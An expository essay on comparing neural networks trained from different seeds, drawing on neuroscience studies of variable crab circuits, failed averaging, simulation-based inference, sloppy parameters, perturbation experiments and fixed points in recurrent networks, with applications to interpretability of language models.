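In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered a general reason to expect transfer. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. The reasoning is that the same world produced all the models' training data. As evidence, Huh and colleagues reported that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models improve.

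According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between models' performance and their similarity appears only with measures that compare nearest neighbors. One common measure of this type finds each input's nearest neighbors in both models and calculates the fraction they share. If 3 of an image's 10 nearest neighbors are the same in both models, the image scores 0.3.

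*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, identifies two reasons why larger models can look more similar than they are. The similarity scores expected by chance depend on the width of the layers. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from, with 144 for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

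Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how high the scores would be if the inputs in the two models did not correspond. After the correction, the trend toward greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, such as CKA, but remained for measures of shared neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the result this way: models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbors, but not to the same degree about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

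This correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best score among many layers can remove a trend in overall geometry, so they consider global convergence an open question. For now, there is better evidence that models agree on which examples are neighbors. That may be enough to match examples between models, but a steering vector also needs the right direction and size.

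Two networks can have similar representations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that networks with random weights have more similar representations than trained ones. If two untrained networks share a design, each tends to give similar activations to similar inputs. A comparison between trained models therefore needs an untrained pair as a baseline.

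### Similar representations, different computations

Two models can have identical representations and still compute their answers differently. Suppose all the test sentences have the order "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At some layer, both models have exactly the same activations, which contain both the first name in the sentence and the name that occurs only once. The first model's later layers output the first name, and the second model's later layers output the name that occurs once. Both models answer "Mary" every time, the CKA between them at that layer is 1, and a probe for either name transfers perfectly. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the first model answers "John" and the second answers "Mary".

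A steering vector would be more informative here, because it changes what the later layers receive. A vector that changed the stored first name from "Mary" to "Anna" would change the first model's answer but not the second's. Even if a vector has the same effect in both models, the steps between the vector and the answer may differ.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. This only seems to contradict the point above, because the paper defines function by what someone could read from a representation. In the example, both names can be read from both models, so the models count as similar under this definition even though each uses a different name.

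*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which similar representations imply similar circuits. One condition is that the distance between the models' implementations is a fixed function of their internal variables. Comparing only that one layer in the example would violate this condition, because the activations are identical but the circuits differ.

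Real language models may also differ mainly in what they do with similar information. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they are most similar in the layers before the answer is determined. They are also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning fails, so a high similarity score on those problems can't mean that they share a method that works.

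## Fitting populations of models instead of one

Neuroscientists long built models by measuring each conductance in many animals and averaging the results. Such a model can behave unlike every animal measured, so many neuroscientists now look for all the parameter sets that fit the data and study what these have in common. Researchers who find that trained models differ inside might try to describe a typical one by averaging their measurements over several seeds, which could cause the same problem.

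### Why averages can mislead

In the early days of circuit research, neuroscientists assumed that one clear example of a connection between two neurons held generally, according to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*. Averaging over many animals was an improvement, but Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) point out that averaging treats the differences between animals as experimental noise. If several combinations of values work, there may be no single true value for the average to estimate.

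Suppose a circuit works only if two conductances, g₁ and g₂, multiply to 16. One animal has the values 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both circuits work. Each conductance averages 5, and 5 × 5 is 25, so a circuit with the average values fails. Measuring more animals of these two types would make the averages more precise, but the circuit would still fail. Taking the square root of 2 × 8 instead gives 4 for each conductance, which works, but a researcher would have to know in advance that the product matters.

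Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same problem in a more realistic case. They had measured three potassium conductances in one type of crab neuron, and each varied about three- to fourfold across 22 preparations. To test averaging, they simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired bursts of exactly one spike. They treated these 164 as the same neuron in different animals and averaged their conductances, but a simulated neuron with the average values fired three spikes per burst.

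The table shows two of the five conductances, in millisiemens per square centimeter. The potassium conductance is the one that ends each spike.

| Model neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A second spike needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to reset the neuron after the first. A neuron therefore fires only once if either conductance is low. On a plot of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L. The average of their conductances lies between the arms, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes.

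Reporting the spread along with the average does not solve this. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, taking the correlations between conductances into account, and only 28% fired single spikes. Charts of each conductance on its own did not reveal the problem either, because they showed one group of neurons and not two. The L appears only when researchers plot each neuron's two conductances against each other, so a laboratory that measured sodium conductance in some animals and potassium conductance in others would miss it.

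Averages sometimes work. In the same study, the average of all the two-spike neurons fired two spikes, and the same was true for each higher spike count. An average fails when it falls outside the region that the working systems occupy, and one cannot tell from the average alone whether it does.

Comparing the averages of two groups can also mislead. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives a hypothetical example in which three measurements describe each brain and every brain with normal vision lies on the surface of a sphere. Healthy people cluster near the north pole and people with epilepsy near the south pole. The groups' averages differ greatly, but everyone in both groups sees normally, so the difference explains nothing about vision. Similarly, if two optimizers produce models whose attention heads differ on average in some property, that property need not affect the models' behavior.

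Averaging also failed for the two small ReLU networks described earlier, but only because their neurons were in different orders. In the toy circuit, the two conductances already correspond across the two animals, and averaging the animals' values still fails. Aligning the neurons of trained networks therefore does not guarantee that an average of the networks will work.

### Databases of simulated models

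Marder and Taylor (2011), in *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks*, argue that researchers should build a population of models that reproduces the behavior of the population of animals the data came from, instead of one model of a circuit's generic behavior. Comparing models that behave alike but differ internally can reveal unsuspected compensation mechanisms.

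The most direct way to build such a population is to list values to try for each parameter, simulate every combination, and keep those whose output falls within an acceptable range. Prinz and colleagues used this database method for the lobster circuits.

In *Variability, Homeostasis per Contents and Compensation in Rhythmic Motor Networks*, Marder describes the earlier database that the cells in the lobster circuits came from. Prinz had first tried to tune each cell's eight conductances by hand and found it frustrating. Prinz then gave each conductance six possible values, including zero, and simulated all 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations. A program sorted the resulting neurons by whether they were silent, fired steadily or fired in bursts.

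A database of models can show, for example, whether all the neurons with one behavior form a connected region, which a single model cannot. This matters in a living animal because neurons constantly replace their channels and grow. A neuron can keep its behavior more easily if it can move gradually from one working combination of conductances to another. Adam Taylor, who worked with Marder, treated two neurons in the database as neighbors if they differed in the value of just one conductance. By moving from neighbor to neighbor, one could reach 99.96% of the steadily firing neurons without leaving that group. The figure was 100% for silent neurons and 99.3% for those with six to ten spikes per burst.

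Populations also show which measurements are worth making when only a few are possible. In a similar model with five conductances, neurons of all three types occurred with both low and high values of every conductance, so no single measurement could predict a neuron's behavior. Three potassium conductances together could not predict it either, but one potassium conductance combined with the sodium and calcium conductances separated the types well.

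The number of simulations needed to build a database grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The cells and synapses of the pyloric circuit have 31 conductances, and trying just five values of each would take about 4.7 × 10²¹ simulations. Prinz and colleagues avoided running that many by first choosing a few suitable cells.

Random search can reduce the computation wasted on models that fit the data poorly. In *Controlling morpho-electrophysiological variability of neurons with detailed biophysical models*, Arnaudon, Reva and colleagues (2023) used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the parameter values that spends most of its time where the model fits the data. They built populations of detailed models of one type of cortical neuron and found that differences in the neurons' shapes were not enough to explain the differences in their electrical behavior. No single best-fitting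 model could have supported this conclusion, because it is about variation among neurons.

No database could cover every combination of a trained network's weights. Even with only two possible values for each of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, the number of combinations would have more than 37 million digits, and almost none of them would predict text. Researchers can instead build a database of training settings, as Bali and colleagues did, but each entry requires a full training run.

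### Learning which parameters fit

Simulation-based inference replaces the database search with a prediction. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Simulation-Based Inference* with a simulator that calculates how far a ball flies when thrown at a given angle. The force is constant, but the wind and the measurement error vary. If the ball lands 13 meters away, the angle was probably either low or high rather than intermediate. A single best estimate would miss one of these two possibilities, and their average would be wrong.

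The method therefore estimates a whole probability distribution, called the posterior. If θ stands for the parameters and x for the output, Bayes' theorem gives

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ),

where p(θ), the prior, describes how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the data. The difficulty is p(x | θ), the probability of the output given the parameters. For most realistic simulators nobody can calculate it, but anyone can run the simulator. The method uses those runs in four steps:

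1. Choose a simulator, a prior for the parameters, and the features of the output that should match the data.
2. Draw many random parameter sets from the prior and simulate each one.
3. Train a neural network to work backward from each output to a distribution q(θ | x) over parameters. Training minimizes the average of −log q(θ | x), which rewards the network for giving high probability to the parameters that really produced x.
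4. Give the trained network the real measurement. It returns an estimate of the posterior.

For the ball, 1,000 simulated throws were enough to train the network, which can then handle new distances without further simulations. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, used this advantage to fit 350 published models of potassium channels. Simulation and training took about 1,150 hours of processor time, after which each new fit took less than 10 milliseconds.

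They also applied the method to the pyloric rhythm, using 18 features of a recording from a crab. They varied all 31 conductances together, which let them look for compensation between cells and synapses without choosing the cells first. Of 18.5 million simulated circuits, only 174,000 had bursts in every cell, and the researchers trained their network on these. Many conductances could take a wide range of values, as Prinz and colleagues had found for the synapses.

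Each conductance can take a wide range of values, but a circuit works only with certain combinations of them. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each conductance separately from its own distribution of good values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

The researchers then took two working circuits with very different conductances and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. Leaving the path in the most damaging direction destroyed the rhythm within 1/27 of the path's length. The same circuit can therefore tolerate much larger changes of some kinds than of others.

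The parameter sets that fit depend on which features of the output have to match. Gonçalves and colleagues fitted the eight parameters of a single simulated neuron, at first using only its spike count. The fitted models produced the right number of spikes at the wrong times. Adding six features of the voltage narrowed the range of parameter values and improved the match.

The method also found solutions that an ordinary optimizer missed. Gonçalves and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best parameter sets found so far and keeps the improvements. The genetic algorithm's solutions fitted the data just as well but came from small parts of the full range of solutions. Training from several random seeds may have a similar bias, so ten models that share a mechanism do not prove that the task requires it. This bias matters less to a developer who wants to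 know about the next model trained the same way, since the same optimizer will produce it.

Simulation-based inference becomes difficult with more than about 30 parameters, so it cannot handle millions of weights, but it might handle a coarser description. A researcher could multiply the output of each of the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit by an adjustable factor, then learn which combinations of factors preserve GPT-2 small's behavior. Testing 18.5 million combinations on 100 prompts of 15 tokens each would require processing about 28 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the number used to train a Pythia model. The result would show how the heads can compensate for one another in GPT-2 small, but models trained from other seeds might use different heads.

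Like a database, the method cannot find circuits with connections that the simulator lacks. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that it is also hard to rule out an isolated group of solutions that the simulations never reached.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Sensitivity analysis starts from one working parameter set and measures how changes to it affect the output. In the toy circuit with conductances 2 and 8, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the product at 16, but doubling both raises it to 64. Researchers call a combination of changes stiff if it has a large effect and sloppy if it has little or none.

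Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, give a general way to find these combinations. They define a cost C as the average squared difference between the outputs of the original model and a model with altered parameters. They then calculate the Hessian matrix

Hⱼₖ = ∂²C / (∂log θⱼ ∂log θₖ),

which describes how C curves as the parameters change. Logarithms make the changes proportional, so that doubling a small parameter counts the same as doubling a large one. Each eigenvector of H is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly that combination affects the output. The distance that the parameters can move before the output changes by a given amount is proportional to 1/√λ.

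For the toy circuit, we can use C = ½(log g₁ + log g₂ − log 16)², which makes all four entries of H equal to 1. The direction that raises both logarithms equally is stiff, with an eigenvalue of 2, while the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount is completely sloppy, with an eigenvalue of 0.

Gutenkunst and colleagues analyzed 17 published models of biological systems, including metabolism and daily rhythms, with about ten to more than 200 parameters each. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so parameters could move over 1,000 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest for the same change in behavior. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear boundary between important and unimportant parameter combinations. The stiff combinations often involved many parameters, so the analysis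 did not produce a short list of important parameters.

Sloppy models can still make precise predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues re-examined a cell-signaling model with 48 parameters, which earlier researchers had fitted to 14 experiments. The plausible range for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, but the fitted models gave nearly the same prediction for how the cell would respond when one signaling pathway was blocked. The experiments had fixed the stiff parameter combinations, and this prediction hardly depended on the other combinations.

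Measuring the parameters one at a time would have been much less efficient. To get a useful prediction that way, researchers would have had to measure all 24 parameters to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 had been measured precisely. A few measurements of a system's behavior can therefore be more useful for predicting it than precise measurements of nearly all the system's components.

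Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modelers should worry more about predictions than about parameter values. They also warn that a wrong model can predict well, for example if it has one pathway where the cell has two in parallel. This is a more serious problem for interpretability researchers, who often want to know which pathways a network uses.

Part of this method is computationally feasible for a trained network. The full Hessian for GPT-2 small would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and take up about 60 petabytes. But multiplying the Hessian by a chosen vector does not require storing the matrix, and takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. Repeating this finds the stiffest directions one after another.

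The sloppy directions are harder to interpret because many come from weight symmetries, which leave the mechanism unchanged. Each attention head in GPT-2 small has two such symmetries, and each allows any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, not just a rotation. Each matrix has 4,096 adjustable entries, so the 144 heads alone account for 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 independent sloppy directions. In the toy circuit, by contrast, a sloppy change strengthens one conductance and weakens the other, which makes a physically different circuit.

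The Hessian also describes only the region around one set of parameters. It could show which small changes to GPT-2 small's weights would leave its behavior nearly the same, but a model trained from another seed may have very different weights and its own stiff directions.

### Parameters that compensate for one another

In the toy circuit, the two conductances vary from animal to animal, but their product is 16 in every animal. A researcher who knows this and measures g₁ = 4 in a new animal can predict that g₂ is also 4. When parameters vary widely but vary together, the relationship between them may be the finding that generalizes.

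Such relationships are hard to see if many parameters share the work of compensating. Suppose that the logarithms of p parameters must add up to a constant, and that the parameters are otherwise alike, with the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair. Since the total never varies,

pσ² + p(p − 1)ρσ² = 0, so ρ = −1/(p − 1).

With two parameters the correlation is −1, with three it is −0.5, and with 31 it is only −0.03. But if we hold all but two of the 31 constant, the correlation between those two is −1 again. So a weak correlation across animals, such as the one Anwar and colleagues found between the LP neuron's currents and its synaptic input, does not rule out compensation.

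The pyloric circuits showed a similar pattern. Across all the working circuits, almost every pair of conductances was only weakly correlated. Gonçalves and colleagues then took 500 working circuits and, for each pair of conductances in each circuit, held the other conductances fixed and calculated which values of the pair would preserve the rhythm. The correlations between these values, called conditional correlations, were much stronger, especially for conductances in the same cell, and were often similar from circuit to circuit. So two conductances can balance each other in much the same way whatever values the rest of the circuit has.

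One such pair is the A-current, which delays firing, and the H-current, an inward current that switches on when the neuron's voltage is very low. Their conductances were positively correlated in all three model cells. This matches experiments on real PD and LP neurons, in which the H-current increased when researchers made the cells produce extra A-current channels.

The same two currents are also linked in models of a different kind of neuron from a different animal. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* reports the link in models of neurons from the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain, but only in models that had H-current channels on the neuron's branches as well as its cell body. Relationships between parameters can therefore transfer further than parameter values, but only under some conditions.

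The best way to compensate can also depend on what has changed. *Compensation of hyperexcitability with simulation-based inference* examines how a simulated network could keep its activity normal after different kinds of damage. When the network lost most of its interneurons, more connections from one type of interneuron to the principal cells could compensate. When the principal cells had 20 times as many connections with one another, the largest adjustment was in the strength of those connections. These are possible ways to compensate, and only experiments can show which of them animals use.

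Trained networks may contain similar relationships. In GPT-2 small, for example, copy-suppression heads partly counteract the name movers. Models trained from other seeds might have stronger heads of both kinds and produce about the same output. A researcher who compared only the name movers would report a difference between the models, although the balance between the two kinds of head was the same.

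Finding such relationships requires more models than most collections contain. With ten seeds, as in PolyPythias, a correlation must exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If 26 heads shared the compensation equally, the correlation between any two would be only −0.04, by the formula above. Statistically controlling for the other 24 heads would require at least 27 models, and even MultiBERTs has only 25.

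Adjusting the heads directly would require fewer models. A researcher could weaken the name movers in one model and measure how much the copy-suppression heads must change to restore the original output. Repeating this in models trained from ten different seeds would show whether the heads balance each other in the same way, even if their strengths and positions differ.

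## Perturbations that separate circuits with the same output

Two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently when disturbed. Neuroscientists look for these hidden differences by heating circuits, changing the chemistry around them or blocking some of their channels, then comparing the responses.

A perturbation reveals a hidden difference between two circuits only if its effect depends on that difference. The toy circuit from the previous section works if its two conductances multiply to 16. Suppose they are 2 and 8 in one animal, and 8 and 2 in another. A drug that removes one unit of the first conductance lowers the product to 1 × 8 = 8 in the first animal and 7 × 2 = 14 in the second, so the animals now look different. A drug that halves the first conductance lowers the product to 8 in both animals (1 × 8 and 4 × 2), so they still look the same.

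### Heating crab circuits until they fail

Marder's group wanted a perturbation that affects every part of a circuit at once. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, they chose temperature because wild crabs have to cope with large changes in it. Heat speeds up all processes in a neuron, but by different amounts. Biologists describe this with the Q₁₀, the factor by which a rate grows when temperature rises by 10°C. If one process has a Q₁₀ of 2 and a process that balances it has a Q₁₀ of 2.5, the ratio of their rates changes by 43% between 7°C and 23°C, and by 71% between 7°C and 31°C. A circuit that depends on their balance may therefore work at moderate temperatures and fail at high ones.

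In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept 32 crabs in tanks at 7°C, 11°C or 19°C for at least three weeks. They then dissected out the stomach's nervous system and heated it in steps of 4°C, from 7°C to 31°C, while recording the pyloric rhythm.

Up to 23°C, the crabs responded in much the same way, and the temperature of their tanks made little difference. In the group from the coldest tanks, the rhythm sped up from 0.73 to 2.79 cycles per second on average, but each neuron still started and stopped firing at nearly the same point in the cycle. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) had found the same stable timing in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*.

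Above 23°C, most of the rhythms became less regular, and many broke down, or "crashed", at different temperatures and in different ways. In some crabs, the LP neuron fell silent while the PD and PY neurons kept bursting. In others, PD and LP fell silent while PY fired continuously. A few circuits still produced a normal rhythm at 31°C.

The researchers analyzed only circuits whose rhythm recovered after cooling, so permanent heat damage doesn't explain these failures. They also heated some circuits more than once. In the example they describe, the second crash at 31°C closely resembled the first, which suggests that how a circuit fails depends on the circuit rather than on chance.

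Tang and colleagues argue that circuits with similar parameters should all crash in roughly the same way, so the variety of crashes is evidence that crabs' parameters differ. The argument is reasonable, but the statistical support is mixed. They measured how much the timing between each pair of neuron types varied from crab to crab, and this variation changed significantly with temperature in only four of nine comparisons (three pairs in each of three groups). Also, a small difference between two circuits can decide which one crashes when both are close to failure, so these results are weak evidence of how much the parameters differ.

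Some of the hidden differences came from the crabs' recent history. At 31°C, circuits from crabs kept in the coldest tanks had less regular rhythms than those from crabs kept in warmer tanks, although the groups were almost indistinguishable at 23°C and below.

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used drugs to isolate the pacemaker neurons from the rest of the circuit. At moderate temperatures, warming sped up the isolated pacemaker, just as it does the whole circuit. Above 23°C, the pacemaker sped up in some crabs, slowed down in others and stopped in many. It seemed to stop in two distinct ways. At least some of the variation between crabs is therefore in the pacemaker itself.

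### Acid, potassium and neuromodulators

Changes in acidity gave a similar pattern. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested 15 stomatogastric ganglia and 15 cardiac ganglia, which drive the heartbeat. They started at pH 7.8 and moved in steps to 5.5 (acidic) or 10.4 (basic), with 15 minutes at each step. Both rhythms generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration, but the animals differed at more extreme values.

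The strongest acid revealed less about differences between stomatogastric ganglia because 14 of the 15 stopped firing. A perturbation so strong that nearly every circuit fails separates them no better than one that has no effect. Some of the variation was also visible before the acid was applied, since ganglia with slower rhythms under normal conditions tended to stay slower in strong acid.

The pyloric rhythm was more sensitive to acid and the heartbeat rhythm was more sensitive to base, although the two ganglia that produce them express almost the same set of ion channel genes. A list of a circuit's components is therefore not enough to predict how it will respond to a perturbation.

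A perturbation with no visible effect can still leave a circuit closer to failure. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated ganglia from 29 crabs in normal, acidic or basic fluid. At low temperatures, the neurons fired at about the same points in the cycle in all three fluids. At 23°C, all 15 ganglia in normal fluid kept a strong, normal rhythm at least 95% of the time, but two of the eight in acid and two of the six in base did not. Each ganglion went through one round of heating at one pH, so the experiment can't show whether the circuits that tolerate heat best in normal fluid also do so in acid.

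Neuromodulators, the signaling chemicals that adjust a circuit's activity, also change how much heat it can tolerate. In *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, Haddad and Marder removed the nerve inputs that normally supply these chemicals to the ganglion, which made the rhythm less stable. Adding oxotremorine or proctolin made the rhythm more resistant to heat, and serotonin made it less resistant. Serotonin's effect is a finding about crabs in general, but crabs still varied considerably in how easily their rhythms crashed, so the crash temperature measured in one crab may not apply to another.

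Blocking a single current can separate general findings from those specific to individual animals in the same way. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature* reports the effects of blocking the H-current while changing the temperature. These effects varied substantially between crabs, probably because some circuits rely on this current more than others. But without the current, the rhythm no longer reliably sped up quickly and smoothly in response to heat.

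In all these experiments, a perturbation can change the circuit it is meant to test. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, researchers exposed ganglia three times to fluid with 2.5 times the normal concentration of potassium. The PD neurons adapted during the exposure and coped better with later ones. If only one of two circuits has been tested before, a difference between them may be due only to the earlier test. With a trained network, researchers can easily avoid this problem by reloading the same saved weights before each test.

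### Testing circuits with known mechanisms

In a normal crab circuit, nobody knows the mechanism in enough detail to check what a perturbation has revealed. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* avoids this problem by using the dynamic clamp to connect pairs of living crab neurons with artificial synapses, so that each neuron inhibits the other and the two fire in turn. The dynamic clamp also adds an artificial H-current to each neuron.

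Such a pair can take turns firing in two ways. In a release circuit, the active neuron's voltage falls until the neuron no longer inhibits its partner, which starts to fire. In an escape circuit, the inhibited neuron recovers by itself, starts to fire and shuts off its partner. The researchers chose between these mechanisms by setting the voltage at which the artificial synapses switched on.

For some settings, the two kinds of circuit did not differ significantly in measures such as rhythm frequency. The researchers concluded that the mechanism is practically impossible to identify from normal firing alone. That may be too strong, since neurons in escape circuits were active for about 20% of each cycle on average, compared with 42% in release circuits. But someone who measured only frequency could easily miss the difference.

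The researchers then heated the circuits from 10°C to 20°C. A computer generated the synapses and the H-current, so the researchers could choose whether heating changed these too.

| What changed with temperature | Release circuits | Escape circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the living neurons | 9 of 15 stopped oscillating | Usually kept a steady frequency |
| The neurons and the strength of the artificial currents | Kept oscillating, but more slowly | Kept a steady frequency |
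| The neurons and both the strength and speed of the artificial currents | Kept a steady frequency | Sped up greatly |

Heating distinguished the two mechanisms in every case, but the telltale difference varied. In the last case, checking only whether the rhythm survived would have revealed no difference. A different response also doesn't always mean a different mechanism, since escape circuits made of two similar neurons withstood the heat, while those made of two very different neurons often crashed.

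Which mechanism was more robust depended on what was varied. When the researchers varied the strength of the artificial currents instead of the temperature, release circuits worked with many combinations of synaptic and H-conductance, while escape circuits worked only if the two were closely matched.

### Properties that hold across a population of models

Researchers know every parameter of a simulated circuit, so they can check how much circuits that respond alike still differ. In *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, the circuits that passed Vargas and Prinz's simulated drug and dopamine tests still differed widely in some parameters.

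In the toy circuit, we know from the normal output only that g₁ × g₂ = 16, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. If removing one unit of g₁ lowers the product to 8, we also know that (g₁ − 1) × g₂ = 8. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives g₂ = 8, so g₁ = 2. One perturbation is enough here because there are only two unknowns and the measurements are exact. The simulated pyloric circuits have 31 conductances, and the test allowed some variation in the output, so many possibilities can remain after a perturbation. Vargas and Prinz also applied their two tests separately, and requiring circuits to pass both could narrow the range further.

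Perturbing a population of models can also reveal something they all have in common. For example, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, mentioned earlier, randomly changed either the 27 membrane conductances or the seven synaptic conductances in 100 pyloric models. It limited the changes to a set percentage, which it raised in steps to 100%. A classifier trained on 1,200 hand-labeled simulations decided whether each altered model still produced the pyloric rhythm.

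The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in their membranes than in their synapses. Similarly, halving either conductance in the toy circuit halves the product whatever the parameter values, so the effect is the same for 2 and 8 as for 8 and 2.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because changing 27 conductances at random gives the rhythm more ways to fail than changing seven. When the researchers varied only two conductances at a time in two models, the rhythm again survived over a larger share of the range for synapses. This supports their conclusion but covers few of the possible pairs. They also caution that all the synapses in these models are inhibitory. Strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect as the receiving neuron approaches the voltage toward which the synapse pulls it, so circuits with mostly excitatory synapses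 might give a different result.

Two circuits may also respond alike to a perturbation only under certain conditions. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built several pyloric models that keep their rhythm over a range of temperatures. As the temperature changes, one current can gradually take over from another, so removing a current can have quite different effects in the same model at low and high temperatures. The effects of ablations in a language model could similarly depend on the choice of prompts.

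### A procedure for comparing models

These experiments suggest a procedure that would also work for trained networks:

1. Collect several circuits or models and check that they behave alike under normal conditions.
2. Choose a perturbation that should affect the suspected difference, and decide in advance which responses to measure.
3. Apply it to every member at several strengths, from one that has little effect to one that makes most of them fail. Start each test from the same state.
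4. Repeat the tests on each member to see how much its response varies by chance.
5. Separate the responses that all members share from those that differ between members by more than they differ between repeats.
6. Try another kind of perturbation, since members that respond alike to one may respond differently to the next.

For example, researchers could gradually weaken the previous-token heads in ten Pythia models trained from different seeds. They might find that every model gets worse at continuing repeated text, but that some tolerate much more weakening than others. They could also give the models unfamiliar inputs, which can separate networks that agree on ordinary ones, as x = −12 did for the small ReLU networks.

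The perturbation has to be equivalent in every model. Adding the same amount to a particular weight in two networks could affect them differently even if the networks differ only by a weight symmetry. Weakening all the heads that do a certain job avoids this problem, but researchers must first identify those heads correctly in each model.

Two models that respond alike to a perturbation may still work differently. The crab circuits responded alike from 7°C to 23°C, but differences appeared at higher temperatures. Testing more perturbations can rule out more of the possible differences, but some perturbations will always remain untested. Haley and colleagues note that it is not yet known whether animals that withstand one extreme condition are better or worse at withstanding others.

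When two models respond differently to the same perturbation, researchers know that they differ internally but not how. Hampton and colleagues make this point about the pyloric circuit, where it is hard to infer which parameters are responsible from the way a rhythm breaks down. Finding the cause requires more targeted experiments, such as isolating the pacemaker or blocking one current at a time.

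## Different solutions in recurrent networks trained on one task

Neuroscientists have also applied population methods to trained networks, mainly recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network receives its input one time step at a time, and its activity feeds back into itself, so it can keep track of what has happened so far. If hₜ lists the neurons' activities at step t and xₜ is the input, then

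hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where training sets the weights in F.

Brain circuits, like recurrent networks, feed back on themselves. Neuroscientists therefore train recurrent networks on tasks like those they give to animals, and study the results for ideas about how a brain might do the same thing. In an artificial network, they can read every neuron and connection. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) acknowledges that the training methods bear little resemblance to learning in a brain. The two may still arrive at similar solutions. Like interpretability researchers, neuroscientists traditionally analyzed a single trained network.

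### Fixed points

To explain a recurrent network, researchers often look for its fixed points, the states where its activity would stay if the input stayed at x\*. Such a state h\* satisfies h\* = F(h\*, x\*). It is stable if activity returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if activity moves away. Researchers usually also include slow points, where activity changes very little over the length of the task.

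A single neuron can illustrate this. Suppose its activity follows

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without input, the neuron has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. This is enough to remember one bit. If the neuron is at −0.96 and receives an input of 3 for one step, its activity jumps to 0.80, then rises to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.96. It stays there until an input of −3 sends it back.

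Three such neurons can store three bits. Together they have 2³ = 8 stable fixed points, which form the corners of a cube, and 19 unstable ones, in which at least one neuron is at 0.

### Different geometry, similar fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks on this three-bit task and two others. One was to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by the input, and the other was to add up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the second. They used 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

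They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity using SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis. On this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

For the three-bit task, they then compared how the fixed points were arranged. They started each network slightly away from each of its fixed points, 100 times per point, and recorded where the activity went. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible memory, with unstable ones between them that directed activity toward the correct stable point.

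The other tasks gave similar results. In the sine wave task, networks had one fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of a loop of activity. In the task of adding up inputs, they had an approximate line of fixed points, and activity moved along it as the total changed. But the simplest architecture represented the total along one direction of its activity, while more complex ones spread it over several.

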